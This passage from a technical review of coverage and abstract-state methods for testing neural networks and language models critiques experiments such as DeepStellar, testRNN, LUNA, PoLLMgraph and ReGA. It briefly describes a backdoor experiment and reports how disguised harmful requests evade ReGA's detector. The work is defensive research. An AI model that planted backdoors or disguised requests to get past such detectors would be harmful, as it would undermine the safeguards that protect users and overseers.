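| MNIST-GRU | Transition guidance | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
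| MNIST-GRU | Random | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| MNIST-GRU | DeepTest | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

Search guided by abstract-state or transition coverage found more failures than random search on both networks. This is the best evidence in *DeepStellar* that the criteria help find errors.

However, the search with the highest coverage did not find the most failures. State guidance found about twice as many failures as transition guidance, but its BTCov was roughly half as high and lower than that of the random search. The random search on MNIST-LSTM found only 2,219 failures, although it reached higher coverage than the suite with 10,000 adversarial images did on the same grid.

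The size of the advantage over random search is also uncertain. State-guided search found 39 times as many failures as random search on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Random search itself found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM, although the two networks are almost equally accurate and the searches started from the same images. A digit missing from the LSTM's random-search count could explain this, since a count of about 22,000 would lower the LSTM ratio to 4. The abstract of *DeepStellar* reports only three times as many failures as random testing, which is close to the GRU ratio, so the lower ratio is safer to rely on.

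DeepTest, which is guided by neuron coverage, found far fewer failures than random search, so a method could outperform neuron coverage and still do worse than random search. This caveat applies to *RNN-Test*, in which Guo, Zhao and colleagues report success rates 4% to 97% higher with their own state measures than with neuron coverage.

State guidance may have found so many failures because it kept returning to the same images. The model of MNIST-LSTM has 632 abstract states, and the seeds already covered 345 of them. An image joins the queue only if it reaches a new state, so at most 287 images could join, compared with up to 5,250 under transition guidance. The state-guided search therefore spent much of its six hours altering a few hundred images. If some of these were close to the border between two digits, almost any further change would have produced another failure.

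### How many failures are different?

Du and colleagues call the failures unique but don't define the term. If "unique" only means that no two images are identical, a 7 rotated by ten degrees and the same 7 rotated by eleven degrees would count as two failures. On the LSTM, state guidance produced an average of 876 failures per seed, many of which may be near-duplicates.

In ordinary software, one faulty line can cause a thousand crashes, and fixing it stops them all. A network has no such line, so testers need another way to group failures. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists several, including the number of seeds that lead to an error and the number of classes among the failed inputs. It also describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2024), who found that existing generators produce many redundant failures from a small range of changes. They propose studying the changes that cause errors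 instead of the individual failed inputs.

Counting failures can give a considerably different comparison from counting the seeds that produced them. In *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a longer paper on testRNN, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) generated 10,000 digit images from 200 seeds, first with random changes and then with a search aimed at targets that testRNN's criteria had not yet covered. The random changes caused 226 failures from 18 different seeds, and the targeted search caused 244 failures from 32 seeds. The targeted search therefore found 8% more failures and 78% more seeds that led to a failure.

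### The same searches with a fixed number of tests

*DeepStellar* gives each search the same time but doesn't report how many images each one tried. Huang and colleagues instead ran the same number of tests for DeepStellar's two guided searches and their own tool. They used another LSTM trained on MNIST, with 100 seeds and 100,000 tests per search.

| Search | BSCov | BTCov | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
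| DeepStellar, state guidance | 80% | 32% | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 82% | 63% | 1,661 |
| testRNN, random changes | 78% | 63% | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted changes | 78% | 64% | 1,830 |

State guidance no longer had an advantage. Transition guidance found 73 more failures, not much more than chance could produce in counts this size. Random changes covered as many transitions as transition guidance and found more failures than either of DeepStellar's searches. The differences in *DeepStellar* may be much larger because some searches tried more images in six hours or altered them more heavily.

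The comparison also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own tool, and they don't report the grid they used for DeepStellar or the changes it made to the images. Their random search was also partly guided, because testRNN gives priority to inputs that are close to an uncovered target or have already caused errors. Unlike DeepStellar, which sets failed inputs aside, testRNN keeps them and alters them again, so one failure can lead to several more.

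Developers of these tools tend to report that their own tool performs best. For example, Guo, Zhao and colleagues report that their tool, *RNN-Test*, produced failures at a rate 53% to 66% higher than testRNN's on an LSTM trained on MNIST.

### Comparing accuracy on covered inputs

For each criterion, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each. They rotated and zoomed the digit images, and changed the speed and pitch of the spoken commands or added noise. For every suite, they compared the network's accuracy on all inputs with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the areas the criterion is meant to cover.

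This gives two sets of accuracies. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_a \left| F_{\text{all}}(a) - F_{\text{covered}}(a) \right|,$$

where $F(a)$ is the share of suites with an accuracy of at most $a$. If a gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time when both sets come from the same distribution, the difference counts as significant.

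They ran the test on three MNIST networks and two speech-command networks, dividing each network's hidden states once with a grid and once with clusters. The table lists how many of these ten settings showed a significant difference.

| Criterion | MNIST (of 6) | Speech commands (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic state | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted state | 1 | 1 |
| States outside the training region | 6 | 3 |
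| Basic transition | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted transition | 6 | 4 |
| New final state | 6 | 4 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | 6 | 3 |
| Basic final state | 3 | 3 |
| Basic label and final state | 6 | 4 |
| The same, weighted towards common pairs | 6 | 4 |
| Label and final state, weighted towards rare pairs | 2 | 2 |

Both transition criteria were significant in all ten settings. Basic state coverage was significant in only one of the six MNIST settings. That result could easily be chance, since six tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Golshanrad and Faghih conclude that the consistently significant criteria are effective in judging test suites.

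The statistical test doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a significant result doesn't establish that higher coverage finds more errors. The network may handle inputs with higher coverage better. This is quite plausible for basic transition coverage, which counts transitions that the network also made in training. If so, a tester who looked for such inputs would find fewer errors per test.

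Two sets of accuracies can also differ just because one comes from fewer inputs. Suppose each suite has 1,000 inputs, 50 of them covered, and the network is right on 90% of inputs whether or not they are covered. Accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on all 1,000 inputs and about 4 on the 50 covered ones. The largest gap between the two distributions would be about 0.3. With 1,000 suites, a gap of 0.06 is statistically significant, so the criterion would pass easily without identifying harder or easier inputs. This may help explain why criteria for new or distant states, which probably pick out few inputs, did so well.

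It is also unclear how Golshanrad and Faghih decided which inputs were covered. Nearly every input passes through some abstract state that training visited. If one visit were enough to count an input as covered, basic state coverage would cover almost the whole suite, leaving hardly any difference to detect. Weights change a suite's score but not the list of covered states, so basic and weighted state coverage should pick out the same inputs. Yet the two gave different results in half of the ten settings.

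Golshanrad and Faghih may have used different weights from Du and colleagues. They describe weighted state and transition coverage as favouring rarely visited states and rarely taken transitions, which is the reverse of *DeepStellar*'s default. If the program followed this description, the weighted results are for measures closer to WSCov′ and WTCov′.

Golshanrad and Faghih could have tested more directly whether suites with higher coverage contained more errors. They had the coverage and accuracy of every suite, and all the suites were the same size, but they don't report this comparison.

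### Evidence from other criteria

The survey by Guo and colleagues counts DeepStellar's experiment with added clips as one of nine studies that enlarge a test suite by adding inputs that cause errors. Five other studies keep the suite's size fixed and vary the proportion of such inputs.

Several studies cast doubt on whether higher coverage finds more errors. Li and colleagues (2019) found that high-coverage suites succeeded mostly because their inputs were generated adversarially. On natural inputs, coverage based on neuron outputs did not correlate significantly with the misclassification rate. Yan and colleagues (2024) used suites of equal size with different proportions of adversarial samples and found no positive correlation for neuron-based criteria. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found correlations for some criteria, but these changed with the suite size, the way the inputs were altered,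 and the dataset.

Guo and colleagues conclude that raising structural coverage does not necessarily find more errors. Most of this evidence comes from feedforward image classifiers and criteria based on neurons, so it applies to abstract states only by analogy. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new criterion of this kind.

Of the criteria Yan and colleagues compared, only surprise coverage correlated with errors. This criterion measures how much the network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data, divides the range of differences into equal sections, and counts the sections that a test suite reaches. It is the most explicitly distance-based of the criteria.

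Testers can also use coverage to choose which inputs to label. They may have a large pool of unlabelled inputs but enough money to label only a few, and want those few to include as many errors as possible. Guo and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues (2022) found coverage did worse overall than DeepGini, which measures how uncertain the network is about its answer. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a version of surprise coverage ranked ordinary inputs better than both neuron-based and uncertainty-based measures. For recurrent networks, developers of newer selection methods report finding more errors by following how the network's state changes along a sequence than by using coverage.

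### Coverage or distance from the seeds

The main objection to the similarity correlations also applies to all these experiments. Stronger changes to an input could raise both coverage and errors, so coverage may only measure how much a test differs from its seed.

Suppose that a tester adds quiet noise to 100 clips and loud noise to another 100, with these results:

| Noise | Failures among clips that reach a new state | Failures among the other clips |
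|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Loud | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Over all 200 clips, those that reach a new state fail more than twice as often as the others. But among clips with the same noise level, reaching a new state makes no difference to the failure rate. The tester could have found the same errors by raising the noise level.

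Huang and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They measured how far the failed images lay from two of the seeds, and DeepStellar's were on average 1.7 and 2 times as far away as testRNN's. They also compared the directions in which the images had moved from a seed $x_0$:

$$\text{Diversity} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{(x_i - x_0)\cdot(x_j - x_0)}{\|x_i - x_0\|\,\|x_j - x_0\|}.$$

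The score would be −1 if every failed image had moved in the same direction. DeepStellar's failures scored −0.47 and −0.44, and testRNN's scored −0.28 and −0.29, so DeepStellar's were less varied as well as more distant. But the measure favours testRNN because it alters digit images by adding random noise. Two random noise patterns over 784 pixels are almost always nearly at right angles, while two changes of brightness move the pixels in much the same direction.

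In the speech experiment, the adversarial clips reached many more states than the altered clips on the finer grids, although Du and colleagues describe both kinds as imperceptibly different from their seeds. Distance between sounds cannot be the whole explanation, because a louder recording can differ from its seed in nearly every sample and still produce almost the same trace. Distance between hidden states could still explain the whole difference. In that case, a tester might do just as well by measuring the average distance between a test's trace and its seed's, without a grid.

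Better evidence comes from an experiment on backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a small mark on an image makes the network give a chosen answer. Huang and colleagues trained one clean network and one with a backdoor, and tested both with marked digits. The marked images covered no more than ordinary test images in the clean network, but in the network with the backdoor they raised coverage on two of testRNN's three criteria by 2 to 7 percentage points. The marks were equally large in both cases, but coverage rose only in the network whose answers they changed.

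However, the increases were small. A 7-point rise in step-wise coverage means covering about two more of the image's 28 rows. The experiment also used testRNN's criteria, and nobody has repeated it with abstract states.

Huang and colleagues also question whether a coverage measure needs to correlate strongly with adversarial samples. They argue that a tester with limited time should look for varied failures that could occur in real use, because fixing these improves reliability most. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the distance of test inputs from their seeds more important, because a search that raises coverage by distorting inputs heavily would find the less realistic failures first.

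Comparing suites of equal size and equal perturbation would separate the effect of coverage from that of distance. A tester could start with the 10,000 altered speech clips that Du and colleagues made, group them by seed, type of change and strength, and then draw many suites with the same number of clips from each group. The suites would still differ in coverage, and the tester could check whether those with higher coverage contained more errors. The type of change has to match because no amount of noise is obviously equivalent to a given change of speed. The suites should also have the same total number of time steps.

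Using the same seeds also matters because coverage depends on how varied the inputs are. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, 5,000 digit images made from seeds of a single class had a step-wise coverage of 43%, while 5,000 made from seeds of all ten classes had 86%. A suite can therefore gain coverage by using seeds from more classes, without distorting the images more or finding more errors.

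## Later uses of the same abstraction

Researchers can also use an abstract model to estimate how likely the network is to be wrong on a single input. A program follows the input's trace through the model and computes a score, as Du and colleagues' detector of adversarial recordings did. Researchers can check the score against labels that record whether each answer was right, a check that most coverage experiments lacked.

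### Predicting errors while the network runs

Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to predict from six features of the input's trace whether a recurrent network's answer is wrong. The last column of the table shows how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

| Feature | What it measures | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Final state share rate | among training inputs that ended in the same abstract state, the share with the same predicted label | 0.777 |
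| Count at final state | the number of those inputs with the same label | 0.134 |
| New transitions | transitions that never occurred in training | 0.050 |
| Mean transition probability | the average probability of the trace's transitions in the Markov chain | 0.019 |
| New states | abstract states that training never visited | 0.013 |
| Trace probability | the product of the transition probabilities | 0.006 |

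In the worked example, T2 has one new state and two new transitions, so its trace probability is 0 and its mean transition probability is 1/4. For T1, these probabilities are 3/8 and 3/4. The first two features use the end of the trace. If a film review ends in a state where one positive and three negative training reviews ended, and the network classifies it as positive, the share rate is 1/4 and the count is 1.

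The AUROC on the five networks for digits and spoken commands was 87% to 93% with clusters as abstract states and 79% to 87% with a grid. It was 6 to 10 percentage points higher with clusters on every network.

These results give little support to coverage, because the two features of the final state account for 91% of the total importance and new states and transitions for only 6%. The split is approximate because the features overlap. For example, any new transition also makes the trace probability zero.

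The share rate probably works as a measure of uncertainty, because it is low when an input ends in a region where the network usually gives a different answer. The network's own output probabilities also measure uncertainty and need no abstract model, but Golshanrad and Faghih don't compare the share rate with them.

The choice of partition may matter less than the Goodness measure suggests. If the grids were the same as in the earlier comparison, the seven-cell grid for the MNIST GRU had a Goodness over two million times lower than that of the clusters, but it still reached an AUROC of 80%, compared with 90% for the clusters.

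### What changes in a transformer

Most later work applies the abstraction to large language models, which are usually transformers. A transformer writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each layer computes a vector for every token:

$$h^{(l)}_{i+1} = f_l\!\left(h^{(l-1)}_1, \dots, h^{(l-1)}_{i+1}\right).$$

No single vector passes from one token to the next, so researchers choose a layer $l$ and treat its vectors $h^{(l)}_i$ at successive tokens $i$ as the trace. They can then apply PCA, partition the vectors and count transitions as before.

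However, the equation for $h^{(l)}_{i+1}$ does not include $h^{(l)}_i$, so an abstract transition is not a step that the network computes. The same is true of the joined states of a bidirectional network. Two texts can have the same vector at the chosen layer and the same next token but different next vectors, because the network also draws on all the earlier tokens.

Whether the method works at all can depend on the choice of layer. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) built an abstract model to detect harmful requests and compared five layers. On Llama 2, vectors from a quarter of the way through the network gave an AUROC of 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, while vectors from halfway gave 99.6%.

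### LUNA

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, tested the abstraction on language models in 180 settings. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on reference texts and save its vectors.
2. Reduce the vectors with PCA and divide them with a grid, k-means or a Gaussian mixture.
3. Build a Markov chain from the transitions, or fit a hidden Markov model. The latter assumes a chain of unobserved latent states, each of which produces the abstract states with fixed probabilities.
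4. Give each abstract state a value, such as the average truthfulness of the answers that pass through it.
5. Score a new text by averaging the values along its trace.

An answer that passes through states with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.4, the average of the three. To detect adversarial texts or sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, Song and colleagues average the transition probabilities instead.

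With the grid, they also tried treating two or three successive vectors as one unit, which lets an abstract state record some history.

The paper is unclear about which vectors it uses. It describes the state of Llama-7b as 131,072 numbers per token, which covers all 32 layers, but elsewhere it treats the 4,096 numbers of one layer of Llama 2 as the full size.

The next table shows the share of settings in which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal texts, followed by AUROCs for those settings.

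| Task | Language model | Significant settings | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| Sentences in an unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 63% | 85% |
| Adversarial texts | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 59% | 83% |
| Adversarial texts | Llama2-7b | 51% | 62% | 80% |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 67% | 71% |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 64% | 69% |
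| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 69% | 90% |
| Faulty code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 67% | 73% |
| Poor code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 66% | 70% |
| Poor code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 70% | 74% |

The averages are modest and exclude the settings that failed the significance test. The best figures are also optimistic, because Song and colleagues picked them from many settings after seeing the results. The highest, 90%, comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

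No type of partition was best for every task. The five best settings for adversarial texts used grids on both models, while the five best for HumanEval used clusters. On several other tasks, the best grid and the best clusters were within a percentage point of each other. The plain Markov chain did better than the hidden Markov model, and the five best settings for every task used it.

Making the partition finer helped only up to a point. With clusters, the AUROC peaked at around 1,000 abstract states. With a grid, it rose at first and then fell to 50%, as it had for the finest grids in *DeepStellar*.

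### Can a tester recognise a good abstract model?

Song and colleagues also computed 12 measures of an abstract model's quality and compared them with its AUROC. They call one of these coverage, but define it as

$$\frac{\text{abstract states that appear only in test data}}{\text{all abstract states}},$$

so a lower value is better. In *DeepStellar*, coverage describes the tests, and reaching an unfamiliar state can be an achievement. In *LUNA*, it describes the abstract model, and an unfamiliar state is a gap in it. The correlation of this measure with AUROC ranged from −0.33 to 0.42 across the tasks, so it is a poor guide to a model's usefulness.

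Sensitivity, the share of vectors that change abstract state after a small disturbance, had correlations between −0.09 and 0.20. Preciseness had much higher correlations, between 0.81 and 1.00, but it compares the abstract states' values with the labels of the test texts, which is almost what the AUROC measures. A tester who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly.

### PoLLMgraph

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, introduced PoLLMgraph to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They reduce the model's vectors with PCA and divide them with a grid or a Gaussian mixture. They then estimate separate transition probabilities for true and false answers, and use Bayes' theorem to classify a new one:

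$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y).$$

Here $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the abstract states in the answer's trace, and $y$ is either "true" or "false". A transition that is twice as likely in false answers as in true ones doubles the odds that the new answer is false.

A second version uses a hidden Markov model with 100 latent states and records how often each occurs in true and false answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four language models with 13 billion parameters. TruthfulQA and HaluEval are question sets for testing hallucination.

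| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, grid | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Markov chain, Gaussian mixture | 72.3% | 65.0% |
| Hidden Markov model, grid | 85.3% | 72.5% |
| Hidden Markov model, Gaussian mixture | 85.3% | 72.3% |
| Neural classifier on the last token's vector | 65.8% | 63.8% |

The Gaussian mixture was clearly better in only one of the four comparisons, the one using the Markov chain on TruthfulQA. Changing the probabilistic model made a much larger difference than changing the partition. The partitions are also hard to compare because the grid probably didn't use the default settings that Zhu and colleagues give, which are 1,024 principal components and 250 abstract states. With that many components, even two intervals per axis would produce $2^{1024}$ possible cells.

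Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the order of the states, which a classifier that sees only the last token can't use. Their formulas point to a different explanation for the best results. To classify an answer with the hidden Markov model, they replace the probability of each latent state given the previous one with its overall frequency in true or false answers. The calculation then becomes

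$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}\Pr(s \mid y)\,\Pr(o_t \mid s),$$

where $s$ runs over the latent states. Shuffling the abstract states in the trace would not change the result. Order matters only while fitting the model, so much of the gain may come from using every token instead of just the last one.

PoLLMgraph's advantage over other methods is also larger when labelled data is scarce. On Alpaca-13B, with 10% of TruthfulQA for training, its AUROC was 85%, compared with 67% for the classifier on the last token. With 75%, the figures were 89% and 84%.

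It also works best on the kinds of questions it was trained on. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on some categories of TruthfulQA and tested it on others, its AUROC fell to around 70%. For example, it classified as factual the false answer that the universe consists of parallel universes, each with its own timeline. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 produced the labels, so the AUROC measures agreement with another language model's labels.

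### A model for one kind of error

Wei and colleagues argue that *LUNA* needs so many abstract states because it is meant to represent everything a language model does. *ReGA* focuses on harmful requests and uses 32 clusters of middle-layer vectors reduced to eight principal components.

They compute the components from a mixture of harmless and harmful texts, so that much of the variance comes from the difference between the two. This makes PCA less likely to discard the relevant direction, as it did in the film-review example.

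The detector scores only the last three tokens. It adds the share of harmless training texts in each token's abstract state to the probabilities of the two transitions between those states. It estimates the transition probabilities from harmless texts alone. One request for a script to exploit software moved from a state with a harmless share of 92% to one with a share of 12%, and that transition had a probability of 0.01.

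On six language models, the average AUROC for requests was 92.0% using only states, 86.5% using only transitions and 97.5% using both. The higher AUROC with both shows that transitions add information about the labels that the states miss.

However, the harmless and harmful requests came from different datasets, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. At the more accurate of its two thresholds, it still caught 87% of harmful texts from other sources and accepted 97% of harmless ones. But it caught only 35% of harmful requests that people had disguised to get past safeguards, and 14% in the hardest collection of such requests. On undisguised requests from HarmBench, a general abstract model in the style of *LUNA* caught 21%, compared with 81% for *ReGA*.

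### State-space models and agents

The original definition of a trace fits state-space models, such as Mamba, better than it fits transformers. These networks read text with a recurrent step of the form

$$s_{i+1} = A_i s_i + B_i x_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ can depend on the current input. The state has a fixed size and passes from token to token, so a tester could profile the network and count states and transitions much as Du and colleagues did.

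The size of the state would be a practical difficulty. A layer with 5,120 channels and 16 numbers per channel holds 81,920 numbers, 40 times as many as DeepSpeech 0.3.0's state vector, and a network has many such layers. *LUNA*, *PoLLMgraph* and *ReGA* were all tested on transformers, so their results don't show how well a few principal components would summarise such a state.

Other researchers have kept the state machine but stopped using the network's internal vectors. *ProbGuard* (2025) builds a Markov chain for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. Each abstract state records whether certain conditions hold, such as whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the stove is on. In one example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from a kitchen with the stove off led to a state with the stove on, a probability of 16.85%. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort an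 agent's interactions into categories, then infers states from differences in what happens next, so a state can reflect earlier events.

States with a known meaning also make it easier to rule out impossible transitions. *ProbGuard* includes a rule for which transitions are possible, and a tester could use it to exclude the rest from a coverage total.
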